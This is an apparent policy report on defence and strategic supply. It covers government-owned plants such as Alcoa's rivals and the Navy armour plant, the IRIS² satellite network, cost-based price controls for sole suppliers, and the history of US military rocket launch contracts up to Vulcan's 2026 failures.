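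An open interface lowers the cost of entering a market, but perhaps not by enough to attract a new supplier. Suppose a complete mobile network costs $2 billion to develop and a radio alone costs $300 million. An open interface lets a firm enter for $300 million, but the firm will stay out if it expects to earn only $200 million. Kuan and West (2021) argue in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* that public money helped to create interfaces in the chip industry. A government that also wants a new supplier may have to pay for development or find buyers. An interface is likely to achieve more where capable rivals already exist, as they did in radio in 1903 and do now among makers of AI models.

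## Public plants and price control

Licences and open interfaces help only if another firm wants to enter the market. When none does, a government can build factories itself and then sell them, run them or keep them in reserve. It can also accept a single supplier and control its prices.

### Alcoa and the wartime plants

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American company making new aluminium from 1909 until 1941. Its basic patents had expired by 1909, but a rival would still have needed ore, large amounts of cheap electricity and factories to turn the metal into products.

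The war created far more demand for aircraft metal than Alcoa could meet. Reynolds, a maker of aluminium foil, opened two smelters in 1941 with federal loans. That year the government also arranged to put $250 million into plants that it would own and private companies would run, according to Time's *More Aluminum*. The cost eventually reached $620 million, according to Judge Knox's 1950 ruling in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. Few other companies knew how to do the work, so Alcoa built and ran eight of the nine government smelters.

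Meanwhile, the Justice Department was suing Alcoa for monopoly. It lost at trial, but in March 1945 an appeals court found that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market for aluminium ingots. The court put off deciding whether to break up the company until the government had disposed of its own plants. A judge would later consider how Alcoa had behaved, so the company had a reason not to obstruct the sales too openly.

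### Selling to Alcoa's rivals

A 1944 law directed officials to dispose of surplus war property in ways that discouraged monopoly. Alcoa favoured a plan that would have given it several of the best plants and had officials advise the court to accept its position as long as it made no more than 75% of the country's aluminium. Stuart Symington, who was in charge of the disposals, rejected the plan. In September 1945 the Justice Department advised that, as a general rule, any sale to Alcoa would break antitrust law.

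Alcoa still held leases on seven of the plants, and most of the leases ran into 1948. But the government could cancel them if output fell below 40% of capacity over six months. Output fell just below that level in the six months to July 1945, and the government gave notice in August.

A new owner also needed Alcoa's technology. Reynolds wanted a plant at Hurricane Creek, Arkansas, that made alumina, the powder from which smelters produce aluminium. The plant processed low-grade local ore using a method Alcoa had patented. On 6 January 1946 Symington publicly accused Alcoa of using its patents to obstruct the deal, and four days later Alcoa offered a free licence.

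In return, Alcoa wanted free use of any improvements the new owners made to its processes. Knox later struck out this condition because it would have discouraged the smaller companies from doing research, since they could never have used an improvement to get ahead of Alcoa. In 1949, Alcoa had 762 research employees and its two rivals had about 88 between them.

The second rival was the industrialist Henry Kaiser's company, which had never made aluminium before. Reynolds and Kaiser leased plants in 1946 and bought most of them in 1949, paying 5% at once and the rest over 25 years at 4% interest. They could pay in aluminium if short of cash. Kaiser paid $36 million for three plants that had cost $90 million to build, according to Time's *Aluminum Kaiser Buys*. Knox estimated that the plants the two companies bought in 1949 were worth about $73 million more than they paid, after allowing for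 wear.

The sales ended Alcoa's monopoly, and its share kept falling. The 1940 figures below are shares of American production of new aluminium. The 1950 and 1955 figures are shares of smelting capacity, from two rulings in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, Knox and the later Cashin (1957).

| Company | 1940 | 1950 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 100% | 51% | 44% |
| Reynolds | – | 31% | 26% |
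| Kaiser | – | 18% | 26% |
| Anaconda | – | – | 4% |

### Why the sales worked

Demand proved large enough for three big producers, but this was far from obvious in 1945. *Time* reported that Americans had never used more than 400 million pounds of aluminium a year in peacetime, while the government's smelters alone could make more than 1.3 billion. Alcoa warned that its new rivals would need subsidies from "cradle to the grave".

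Aluminium then replaced other materials in thousands of products, and the Korean War brought new military orders. The government offered to buy as much as five years' output from new smelters if the companies couldn't use or sell it. It also let them write off most of the building costs against tax within five years. National capacity more than doubled between 1950 and 1955, and Kaiser's roughly tripled.

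The plants were also ready to use, so Reynolds and Kaiser avoided years of construction and most of the financial risk. But a finished plant was valuable only if it could run cheaply. Smelting a pound of aluminium takes about 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and Knox estimated that a smelter could not compete if it paid more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two of the government's smelters had paid about 0.65 cents during the war, and those two and two others never made aluminium again.

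Finally, the government kept most of the plants away from Alcoa. Otherwise Alcoa could probably have outbid anyone, since it had more money and experience. But Alcoa did buy a factory in Pennsylvania in 1946, and Knox let it buy a smelter in New York that nobody else could run.

The new companies still depended partly on Alcoa at first. Kaiser bought 92% of its ore from Alcoa between October 1946 and September 1949, and its production costs were about 10% higher than Alcoa's. Knox also worried about Aluminium Limited, a Canadian company that was the world's largest producer, because the same few families controlled both it and Alcoa. He refused to break up Alcoa but ordered its shareholders to give up their stakes in one company or the other.

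The cheap sales also made it harder for a fourth company to enter, because it would have had to pay full price for its plants. Apex, which made aluminium from scrap, negotiated for government support in 1951 but concluded that it could not make a profit at the going price of 18 cents a pound. Wheland, a machinery manufacturer, gave up because it couldn't finance plants costing about $85 million. Even in a fast-growing market with public help, only Anaconda, a much richer copper company, had opened a new smelter by 1955.

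Three suppliers gave the government more security than one, but price competition was limited. *Mergers and acquisitions* (2024) describes Alcoa, Reynolds, Kaiser and three foreign companies as an oligopoly that lasted for 30 years after the war. The six companies could set prices by adjusting their stocks and output, and they built spare capacity ahead of demand, which discouraged newcomers.

### The Navy's armour plant

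An earlier attempt to use a public factory against powerful suppliers went much worse. Before the First World War, only three American companies, Carnegie, Midvale and Bethlehem, could make armour plate for battleships. According to *Origins*, a history of the factory, pricing scandals in the 1890s had damaged the companies' relations with Congress.

When Josephus Daniels became navy secretary in 1913, the three companies bid almost exactly the same price, about $454 a ton. They may not have needed a secret agreement to do so, because the Navy had usually divided its orders among them and none stood to gain much by undercutting the others. Daniels came to believe that only the threat of a government plant would produce reasonable bids.

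As Congress debated the plant in 1916, Bethlehem offered to sell armour at whatever price the Federal Trade Commission considered fair. Accepting would have given the Navy a form of price control without the expense of a plant. Congress voted for the plant anyway that August, and the government built it at South Charleston, West Virginia, for more than $10 million, according to the Historical Marker Database's *Ordnance Plant*.

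According to *Construction*, another part of the plant's history, labour shortages and influenza delayed the work, and the armour plant did not pour its first steel until February 1921. A year later the main naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that stopped most battleship building. The Navy then needed almost no armour from any supplier, and the plant stood idle until 1939.

Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*, concludes that the plant failed in its intended purpose but had other uses. Officials treated it as a "yardstick", a public operation whose costs show whether private prices are fair. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, later used the same idea. A yardstick can mislead if the public plant's accounts leave out taxes and interest that a private company has to pay. An idle plant also provides no current costs to compare with private prices.

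In June 1939 the Navy hired Carnegie-Illinois Steel, a successor to one of the original three companies, to run the plant for its costs plus a fixed fee. The plant made naval weapons and armour through the Second World War. Keeping the plant had given the Navy extra capacity when it was needed, but the Navy still depended on an established steelmaker to run it. A defence contractor bought the site in 1961.

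When it mattered, the armour plant had none of the three conditions that helped Reynolds and Kaiser. It had one customer, which stopped buying, whereas Kaiser could sell aluminium to thousands of manufacturers. The plant took about three and a half years to build, and an incumbent ran it when it finally had steady work.

### Europe's IRIS² network

The European Union is trying to build an alternative to Starlink, whose owner refused to extend coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea. The planned network, IRIS², is meant to give European governments secure communications, with spare capacity for sale to businesses.

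In 2022 the European Commission expected IRIS² to cost about €6 billion and to provide full service in 2027. By December 2024, when it signed a 12-year contract with a group led by the satellite operators SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat, the cost had risen to €10.6 billion and the date had slipped to about 2030. Public money is to cover about €6.5 billion and the companies the rest. IRIS² is to have about 290 satellites, compared with the more than 9,000 that Starlink had in orbit at the start of 2026.

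In January 2026 the EU began a smaller service called GOVSATCOM, which shares capacity on satellites that member states already have. The Commission hoped to offer the first government services on IRIS² itself in 2029.

IRIS² meets one of the three aluminium conditions, since the rules reserve the main contract for European companies, which excludes SpaceX. But the EU has no finished network to hand over. It must pay to build and launch new satellites, and satellites in low orbits usually need replacing within about a decade, whereas Kaiser's smelters ran much longer.

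Demand is also less certain. European governments need only a modest amount of secure capacity, so the companies must recover their share of the cost from commercial customers who can choose Starlink. Germany has been planning a separate military network, which could take away one of the largest government users.

The EU has also become dependent on a single group to create its second supplier. Airbus and Thales had been expected to help lead the project but withdrew from that role before the contract was signed, and only one group remained in the competition. If that group asks for more money or falls further behind, the Commission has nobody else ready to take over.

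Still, IRIS² could be useful without matching Starlink. Most of Starlink's traffic comes from households and businesses, and a government could do without much of it in a crisis. A network that kept military headquarters, embassies and emergency services connected would reduce Starlink's leverage over Europe even if it carried a tiny fraction of the traffic. But IRIS² won't be available until about 2030, and European governments will need other backups until then.

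### How to regulate a sole supplier's price

Price control is quicker than building a factory, because the government can use it with the supplier it already has. Britain introduced a system for defence contracts in 1968, a few years after the electronics company Ferranti had to repay £4.25 million of excess profit on a missile. That system rested on an agreement with industry, which Parliament replaced with legal powers in 2014. The new rules took effect that December and generally cover defence contracts worth at least £5 million that the Ministry of Defence awards without competition.

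The price of a contract is its allowable costs plus a percentage of those costs as profit. A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, belongs to that contract and is reasonable. For example, a shipyard building a warship under such a contract could charge for the steel in the warship, but not for the steel in a ferry it was also building. Officials could also reject the cost of steel that the yard had carelessly ruined.

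The profit rate starts from a baseline that the defence secretary sets each year on the advice of the independent Single Source Regulations Office, which looks at the profits of comparable companies. The baseline has ranged from about 7% to 11% of cost. Negotiators can raise or lower it by up to a quarter depending on how much risk the supplier takes, and can add up to two percentage points to reward good performance. If a contract has allowable costs of £100 million, a baseline of 8% and one extra percentage point for risk, the price is £109 million.

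Suppliers must report their estimated and actual costs, and the ministry can inspect their records. If the two sides disagree about whether a cost is allowable, either can ask the office to decide.

The American system concentrates on whether the supplier told the truth when it agreed the price. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a company negotiating a large contract without competition must hand over facts that would affect the price, such as quotations from its own suppliers and records of working hours, and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If auditors later find that it left out a cheaper quotation, the government can reduce the price to recover the overcharge.

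The United States has no equivalent of Britain's baseline profit rate. Negotiators set a profit target based on the supplier's risk and investment, and the law caps the fee on most cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts at 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research.

Both systems apply only above a minimum contract size, so most of TransDigm's aircraft parts were exempt. Congress exempted more American contracts in the defence act for 2026 by raising the threshold for certified data to $10 million. American law also exempts commercial products, on the theory that other customers keep their prices down, but a part can count as commercial even if only one company makes it.

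### The trouble with paying for costs

A supplier whose profit is a percentage of its costs has little reason to reduce them. At an 8% rate, a job that costs £100 million earns £8 million, and the same job done wastefully for £120 million earns £9.6 million. American law bans such contracts. The fee must stay the same when costs rise, which removes the reward for waste but gives the supplier no reward for cutting costs.

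A price fixed in advance lets the supplier keep what it saves, but also gives it a reason to exaggerate its expected costs. A common compromise is to share the difference between the target cost and the actual cost. Suppose the two sides agree a target cost of £100 million, a profit of £8 million and an equal split of any saving or overrun. If the work costs £90 million, the supplier earns £13 million and the government pays £103 million instead of £108 million. If it costs £110 million, the supplier earns £3 million.

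The result depends on whether the supplier was honest when the target was set. If it knew all along that the work would cost £90 million, it has earned an extra £5 million by misleading the government. Auditors can check wages and invoices, but it is harder to tell whether a job that used 50 engineers needed only 40, especially when no other company does similar work. A supplier may also avoid saving too much on one contract, because officials will use its lower costs to set the price of the next.

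### The case for one regulated supplier

Even with these faults, regulating one supplier can cost less than maintaining two. In the earlier example of 1,000 missiles, splitting the order added 24% to the cost on an 80% learning curve and 11% on a 90% curve. If setting up the second firm costs $20 million, the increases rise to about 36% and 16%. If the government allows the same profit rate either way, one firm is cheaper unless the lack of a rival raises its costs by more than splitting the order would.

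Regulation is therefore most attractive where small orders are very inefficient and officials can judge costs reasonably well, as with nuclear submarines. Britain assembles all its submarines at BAE Systems' yard in Barrow, which finishes one only every few years. If the work were split between two yards, each might wait most of a decade between submarines, and the Astute programme showed how expensive it is to recover skills after a long gap. A second yard would save money only if it made BAE dramatically more efficient.

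This argument gets some support from the finding that the American defence mergers of the 1990s did not measurably raise costs, although most of those markets still had several suppliers. A large contractor that relies on government orders also has good reason to cooperate with auditors. A company with mostly commercial customers may refuse to show them its accounts, and the government might lose a good supplier by insisting.

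### What price control cannot do

Controlling a supplier's prices does not ensure that its factory keeps running. In October 2024 a fire broke out in the hall at Barrow where BAE assembles submarines. Britain's pricing rules could help determine which repair costs the government should pay, but they could not provide another place to build submarines.

Price control, if badly applied, might even make such failures more damaging. A spare machine or a large stock of parts looks wasteful in an ordinary year, so an official trying to save money might refuse to count it as a reasonable cost. A government that relies on one regulated supplier should therefore decide how much spare capacity it wants and pay for it openly.

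Price control also does little to protect a government from a supplier's leverage. Officials could cap what SpaceX charges for Starlink and still have no way to connect their troops if the company's owner refused to provide the service.

A government can deal with a hostile or departing owner more directly by buying the supplier. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence paid £2.56 million for Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes large steel parts for Britain's nuclear submarines, and planned to invest up to £400 million over ten years. No private owner can now close the company or use it to pressure the government. But the ministry still depends on one site, and most of the investment is going into replacing that site's old equipment.

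## American rocket launch, from the Space Shuttle to SpaceX

Since 1982 the United States has relied on a public agency for its military launches, then on three private companies, then two, then one, and then two again. By late 2026 only one of them had a rocket that could fly.

### The Space Shuttle and the Air Force's backup

In the early 1980s the government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the Space Shuttle, which NASA owned and ran. Most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed, so each flight would be cheap only if NASA flew often. NASA planned for 24 flights a year, though it never managed more than nine, and it wanted every satellite it could get. In July 1982 President Reagan made the Shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian satellites, and the makers of the older Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets began to wind down production.

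Edward Aldridge, the Air Force's under secretary, also ran the agency that operates American spy satellites. He feared that one Shuttle accident could leave the country unable to launch the largest of them, and he proposed buying ten big rockets as a backup. NASA objected because every satellite moved to another rocket would make the remaining Shuttle flights more expensive. In February 1985 Reagan approved a compromise that let the Air Force buy its ten rockets and fly about two a year from 1988, but required it to use at least a third of the Shuttle's flights over the next decade. Martin Marietta won the contract with a rocket that became the Titan IV.

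On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA did not fly a Shuttle again for 32 months. The Air Force still had some older Titans, but one had failed the previous August and the next exploded in April 1986, seconds after liftoff. A Delta failed in May. The faults were unrelated, but for several months the United States could launch almost no large payloads. O'Connor and Curlee found that the country made fewer than ten launches a year over the next two years, about half the earlier rate, and took four years to start reducing the backlog of satellites.

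The Air Force ordered the Titan IV as a backup to the Shuttle a year before the Challenger disaster, but the rocket did not fly until June 1989, more than eight months after the Shuttle had returned to service. The early order did allow the Air Force to respond to the disaster by raising the number of rockets from 10 to 23 instead of starting a new design.

Switching from the Shuttle to other rockets was also hard because engineers had designed a new series of GPS navigation satellites to ride in the Shuttle. Moving them to a new version of the Delta delayed them by about two years. The Air Force had also spent more than $3 billion on a Shuttle launch site in California that never launched one. By 1990 it was buying rockets from Martin Marietta, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, but Martin Marietta's Titan IV was much more powerful than the other two companies' rockets, and neither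 could have replaced it.

### Keeping both Boeing and Lockheed Martin

In 1994 the government began a programme to replace these rockets with cheaper ones. The Air Force at first planned to choose a single winner. By 1997 mergers had left two candidates, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and the Air Force decided to keep both. It expected commercial customers to pay much of the cost of having two rocket makers, because several companies were planning large satellite networks for telephone and internet services.

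In October 1998 the Air Force gave Boeing and Lockheed Martin $500 million each towards developing new rockets and divided the first 28 launches between them. Boeing received 19 for $1.38 billion, and Lockheed Martin nine for about $650 million. Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V both first flew in 2002, but by then the commercial launch market had collapsed. Some satellite companies had gone bankrupt and others had cancelled their plans. The two manufacturers had built factories and launch pads for dozens of launches a year, but the government was almost the only customer left.

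Having a second supplier gave the Air Force more power over Boeing. Investigators found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during the contest, and prosecutors charged two Boeing employees with industrial espionage. In July 2003 the Air Force moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed Martin and barred Boeing's launch business from new contracts for 20 months, which would have been very hard to do if Boeing had been the only supplier.

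Congress wrote the assured access policy into law that November. The government was now legally committed to two rockets, but it had too few launches to keep two companies profitable.

### The merger that created ULA

In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to combine their rocket businesses in a joint company, United Launch Alliance. They said this would save the government $100–150 million a year. The Federal Trade Commission would normally oppose a merger that left one supplier. But the Pentagon told the commission that this merger would make launches more reliable, because a single workforce would launch more often than either company's had, and engineers could use improvements to one rocket on the other.

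The commission allowed the merger in October 2006, with conditions. For example, ULA had to treat all satellite makers equally, and its two owners had to consider rival launch companies when they sold the government a satellite with launch included. According to Su and colleagues, William Kovacic, then a commissioner, later explained that the approval assumed that the gain in reliability would be significant and that the Pentagon and NASA would do their best to help new launch companies enter the market.

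ULA kept both rockets in production, which satisfied the assured access law. If engineers found a serious fault in the Atlas V, the military could still use the Delta IV. But the two rockets used versions of the same upper-stage engine. When that engine lost thrust on a Delta IV in October 2012, the next Atlas V launch slipped to December while engineers checked whether its engine had the same problem. Having two rockets from one company also did not limit the price.

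Su and colleagues collected launch prices from contracts, official reports and the trade press. These are their averages for US government launches, per kilogram that the rocket can carry to a low orbit, in 2010 dollars:

| Period | Supplier | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | Boeing and Lockheed Martin | $8,200 |
| 2007–2016 | ULA | $11,000 |
| 2017–2023 | ULA | $10,300 |
| 2017–2023 | SpaceX | $3,600 |

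The average price rose by about a third after the merger. The government also reimbursed ULA for its launch pads and other infrastructure under separate contracts, which the table leaves out. Critics in Congress put those payments at about $800 million a year. GAO complained in 2014 that splitting the contracts this way gave the Pentagon little insight into what a launch cost.

### Did the merger help the government?

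Su and colleagues concluded that the government gained from the merger because of the link between experience and reliability, even though it paid more per launch.

One study covered 1,934 government launches by the United States, Russia, China and other countries between 1985 and 2024, of which 96.3% succeeded. Doubling the number of times a rocket had flown in the previous two years, the study's measure of experience, raised the chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, which cuts the risk of failure by roughly a third. Governments might give their most difficult missions to little-used rockets, which would distort the comparison, but the result hardly changed when the study also modelled how governments choose rockets.

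A launch failure is costly because the satellite is often worth far more than the rocket. An Air Force official said an earlier GPS satellite cost about $500 million and a Falcon 9 launch about $65 million. Su and colleagues estimated that doubling a rocket's launch experience made a typical launch worth $25 million more to the government.

A model of the American launch market has 20 opportunities to launch each year. Each time, the rocket makers offer prices, and the government picks a rocket or decides not to launch. Every launch adds to a rocket's experience, which makes it more reliable and cheaper to build, but a rocket that stops flying loses half its experience in a year. Both sides plan ahead, so a company may sell below cost to gain experience, and the government may buy a launch partly to keep a rocket maker in practice. After the merger, a launch of either ULA rocket adds to the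 experience of both.

Su and colleagues had no records of the companies' costs, so they assumed an 85% learning curve. They estimated most of the other quantities from prices and from 267 US government launches between 2002 and 2023. They could then run the model with and without the merger. In their results for 2002–2016, the benefit to the government is what its launches were worth to it, minus what it paid:

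| Scenario | Launches a year | Price per kilogram | Benefit to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger in 2006, as happened | 6.5 | $10,470 | $360 million a year |
| No merger | 3.4 | $10,050 | $290 million a year |
| ULA exists from 2002 | 8.4 | $10,570 | $400 million a year |
| ULA exists from 2002, without shared learning | 2.7 | $10,130 | $290 million a year |

In the model, two separate companies would have charged a little less, but neither would have flown often enough to become as reliable as ULA. The merger benefited the government only because ULA applied what it learned from each rocket to the other.

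Some evidence suggests that the learning was shared. ULA moved production of both rockets to one plant in Alabama, and more launches of one rocket were associated with better reliability in the other. When Su and colleagues removed shared learning from their model, the number of launches it predicted for the ULA years fell by 32%. But launches could have increased after 2006 for other reasons, such as the completion of delayed satellites. When Su and colleagues assumed that experience did not reduce costs, their estimates attributed more of the increase to greater government demand. They say their general conclusions also hold under that assumption.

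The weakest part of the result is the estimate that the United States would have launched only half as often without the merger. Officials who have paid $500 million for a satellite are unlikely to leave it in storage because the rocket is slightly less reliable. The model also shows prices rising by only 8% between the first two periods, while they actually rose by 34%. If the merger caused the rest of that increase, it cost the government more than the model estimates.

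Su and colleagues also left out the fixed cost of keeping each rocket in production, and no rocket in their model is ever grounded. The model is therefore useful for studying price and reliability, but not for estimating the value of a backup.

The commission thought that blocking the merger might not preserve two suppliers, because the government might then choose one company permanently so that its rocket would gain experience faster. Su and colleagues estimated that in 2007 the merger was worth $2.5 billion more to the government than keeping two separate companies, and $2.8 billion more than buying only the Atlas V.

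In the model, a government that considers only the immediate value of each launch does badly when two companies compete, because neither sells enough to gain experience and launches almost stop. When ULA is the only supplier, however, the government does better if it commits to considering only the immediate value. ULA then cuts its prices because it can no longer count on the government to pay extra to keep it in practice, and the value of the government's future launches rises from $8.7 billion to $11.4 billion. A buyer should therefore pay to keep its suppliers experienced when it has two, but be much less willing to do so when it has only one.

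### SpaceX's lawsuit and lower prices

In 2013 the Pentagon agreed to buy 35 rocket cores, the main bodies of the rockets, from ULA over five years, hoping that a large order would reduce the price. SpaceX had been flying its Falcon 9 rocket since 2010, partly with money from NASA's cargo programme, but the Air Force had not yet certified it for military satellites. In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force, arguing that it should have been able to compete for some of those launches. It dropped the case in January 2015, when the Air Force promised to open more launches to competition and to finish certifying the Falcon 9.

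The Air Force expected to spend about $60 million on certifying SpaceX's Falcon 9 and had about 100 people working on it. It certified the rocket in May 2015 and awarded SpaceX its first contract, to launch a GPS satellite, the following year. The price was 40% below ULA's, although ULA had not bid, partly because of limits on its use of Russian engines. ULA then cut its rocket prices by as much as a third. SpaceX launched its first national security satellite in 2017.

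The large order does not seem to have been necessary to get a good price. SpaceX charged $96.5 million for one GPS launch in 2017 and $290 million for three in 2018, or about $96.7 million each. Across all the contracts, Su and colleagues found that doubling an order was associated with a price only about 5% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Su and colleagues valued all the government's future launches, as of 2017, at $20.7 billion with SpaceX in the market and $12.8 billion with only ULA's older rockets. About $2.7 billion of the $7.8 billion gain came from SpaceX's commercial launches, which gave the company experience with the Falcon 9 at no expense to the government. The whole gain was many times what NASA had spent on developing its cargo suppliers.

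The gain came mostly from lower prices. Even if the military had never needed a backup, a second supplier would have been worth having.

### Vulcan and the next round of bets

The Atlas V depended on Russian engines. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress limited how long rockets with those engines could launch national security satellites (Smith, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly*). ULA decided to replace both the Atlas V and the more expensive Delta IV with a new rocket, Vulcan.

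Competition from SpaceX gave ULA another reason to replace its old rockets. In the model, ULA has a 14% chance of launching a cheaper rocket in 2017 if it faces SpaceX, compared with 6% if it does not. With SpaceX in the market, ULA's old rockets earned so little that it had almost nothing to lose by replacing them. Su and colleagues estimated that a working Vulcan in 2017 would have been worth a further $2.8 billion to the government, which had committed about $1.2 billion to its development by 2018. On those figures, Vulcan was a reasonable investment, but it first flew in January 2024, about five years later than ULA had planned.

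The Air Force spread its money more widely in October 2018. It offered up to $967 million to ULA for Vulcan, $792 million to Northrop Grumman for its OmegA rocket, and $500 million to Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin for New Glenn. SpaceX received nothing, partly because the Air Force thought its proposal relied too much on the unproven giant rocket that later became Starship. SpaceX sued again over the decision and lost.

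The Air Force planned to buy launches from only two companies. Blue Origin objected in 2019 that this would give the losers too little reason to keep developing their rockets. The Government Accountability Office replied that procurement rules did not oblige an agency to make extra awards for the sake of future competition.

In August 2020 the military chose ULA and SpaceX for more than 30 launches planned between the 2022 and 2027 financial years (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). SpaceX was to receive about 40% of the launches and ULA 60%, although ULA's Vulcan rocket had not yet flown. The government stopped its development payments to Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman, and Northrop Grumman cancelled its OmegA rocket the next month. Blue Origin continued because Bezos could afford to fund it, but an owner's wealth is a poor basis for deciding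 which future suppliers survive.

Vulcan's delays increased SpaceX's share of the missions. By the end of the ordering period ULA had 26 missions and SpaceX 22, and the military later moved some of ULA's missions to SpaceX's Falcon 9.

For the next round, the Space Force, which had taken over military launch, divided its missions into two groups. The first group is similar to commercial missions, and companies with new rockets can compete for it. The second has stricter security and performance requirements. In June 2024 the Space Force chose its first three companies for the easier group, worth up to $5.6 billion in all (Albon, 2024, *Space Force picks three firms to compete for $5.6B in launch contracts*). In April 2025 it divided 54 of the harder missions, to fly between 2027 and 2032, among the same three companies. The missions and contract values below come from Albon (2025), *Space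 Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*.

| Company | Missions | Contract value | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $211 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.3 billion | $279 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.3 billion | $329 million |

If SpaceX had flown all 54 missions at its own average price, the government would have paid about $2.1 billion less, or roughly $350 million a year. This is only a rough measure of the extra cost of using the other two companies, because some missions are much harder than others and SpaceX might have asked for more if it had been the only bidder.

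The Space Force had certified Vulcan, which had flown twice, a few days before the awards. New Glenn was not certified, but its one flight made it eligible to compete. The Space Force assigned nearly half of its hardest missions to these two rockets.

### The failures of 2026

SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national security launches in 2025, according to Defense One's *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows 'fragility' of national-security launch plans* (2026). ULA flew the other, on Vulcan.

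The nozzle failed on one of Vulcan's four solid rocket boosters less than 30 seconds into the rocket's fourth flight, on 12 February 2026. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) explains that the same kind of failure had occurred on the second flight, in October 2024, and that ULA thought it had solved the problem. Both times the rest of the rocket made up for the lost thrust, and the satellites reached the right orbits.

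The Space Force certified Vulcan after the first of these nozzle failures, a decision that looks worse now that the fault has recurred. But it acted cautiously in February, stopping military flights on Vulcan even though the mission had succeeded.

On 28 May a New Glenn rocket exploded during a test firing and damaged Blue Origin's only launch pad. A few hours later SpaceX launched a military payload from a site nearby. Just before the accident, the Space Force had ordered a launch from Blue Origin for late 2027 or early 2028. Blue Origin hoped at first to fly again by the end of the year, but by November it was aiming for January. SpaceX needed more than a year to repair a launch pad after a Falcon 9 exploded there in 2016, though it had another pad to use in the meantime.

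In July the Space Force allowed two more companies, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, to compete for its easier missions, but neither could soon provide another rocket. Impulse makes vehicles that move satellites between orbits and relies on other companies' rockets to reach space. As of October, Relativity, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space had yet to make a successful test flight of their new rockets, according to InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report.

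When the Space Force moved six launches from Vulcan to SpaceX in October, it meant to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions in return, so that each company would keep the same number of launches. ULA would lose little income, but it would miss out on experience when it most needed it. Vulcan flew only twice in the two years before its November failure. The same count for the Falcon 9 was 157 by the end of 2024.

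The Space Force recently tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them. Politico reported this, citing two people familiar with the missions, according to Boggioni (2026) in *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*. Two of the missions were for a planned network of hundreds of military satellites in low orbits. SpaceX did not comment, and there is no sign that it was trying to influence the government.

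Vulcan returned to flight on 15 November with redesigned nozzles and 40 satellites for Amazon's internet service. All six boosters seemed to work, but the main stage then produced too little thrust, and the rocket failed to reach orbit. ULA said three days later that the engines had probably received too little fuel, according to Novelly. Of Vulcan's five flights so far, two went as planned, two had booster failures, and one lost its satellites.

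In October, Brigadier General Eric Zarybnisky, who oversees national security launches, told Politico that he wasn't worried about being able to fly any of the missions. After the November failure, the Space Force still expected its suppliers to launch national security missions in the coming months. That may well be right for the next few months, because the Falcon 9 is working and SpaceX already has contracts for many of the missions.

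The longer-term prospects are worse. SpaceX plans to scale down the Falcon 9 and rely on Starship, which it seems to have designed mainly for its own Starlink satellites. Even before Vulcan's failure, the research firm Quilty Space forecast a worldwide shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy rocket launches by 2030, with the worst shortage in 2028. Commercial satellite makers fear that Falcon 9 launches will be hard to book after 2028, so the Space Force may have to compete with them for the remaining flights.

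SpaceX has little financial reason to keep an older rocket in production for military customers. Its launch business lost about $657 million in 2025, while Starlink earned $4.4 billion, according to Defense One.

### Shared engines, boosters and launch sites

Even if Vulcan and New Glenn both fly reliably, they will not be fully independent of each other, because both use Blue Origin's BE-4 engine. Vulcan's first stage has two and New Glenn's has seven. A serious fault in the BE-4 would ground both rockets and leave the Space Force with only SpaceX. ULA also relies on a competitor for military launches to supply Vulcan's main engines, and late deliveries of those engines were one reason for Vulcan's delays.

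ULA's early finding that the engines did not cause the November failure is therefore good news for Blue Origin. If investigators trace the failure to the engine after all, New Glenn's return could also be delayed.

The military ended its dependence on Russian engines by accepting dependence on Blue Origin's BE-4, which powers the first stages of both Vulcan and New Glenn. This was probably a good exchange, because the United States can inspect an American factory and help to repair it, and a hostile government cannot cut off the supply. But the Atlas V and the Falcon 9 had no major engine in common, so they gave better protection against a technical fault than Vulcan and New Glenn will.

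All three companies also launch from Cape Canaveral in Florida, and the military's other main launch site is Vandenberg in California. A Space Force planning document warns that relying on these two bases leaves launches vulnerable to natural disasters and other disruption.

Todd Harrison, whose model of split orders appears earlier, told Defense One that the government must pay for spare launch capacity because profit-maximising companies would not build enough. A spare launch pad would have helped Blue Origin in May more than another competitor would have. Building one would probably also cost much less than developing a new rocket.

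### Did the money buy a backup?

The military has had two independent companies able to launch its satellites for about ten of the 20 years since ULA's formation:

| Period | Companies able to launch | State of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 – May 2015 | 1 | ULA has two rockets with related upper-stage engines |
| May 2015 – July 2024 | 2 | SpaceX and ULA compete, though for years only ULA can launch the heaviest satellites |
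| July 2024 – March 2025 | 1 | ULA's older rockets have flown their last military missions, and Vulcan is not certified |
| March 2025 – February 2026 | 2 | Vulcan is certified and flies two military missions |
| Since February 2026 | 1 | The Space Force has paused Vulcan's military flights, and New Glenn is not certified |

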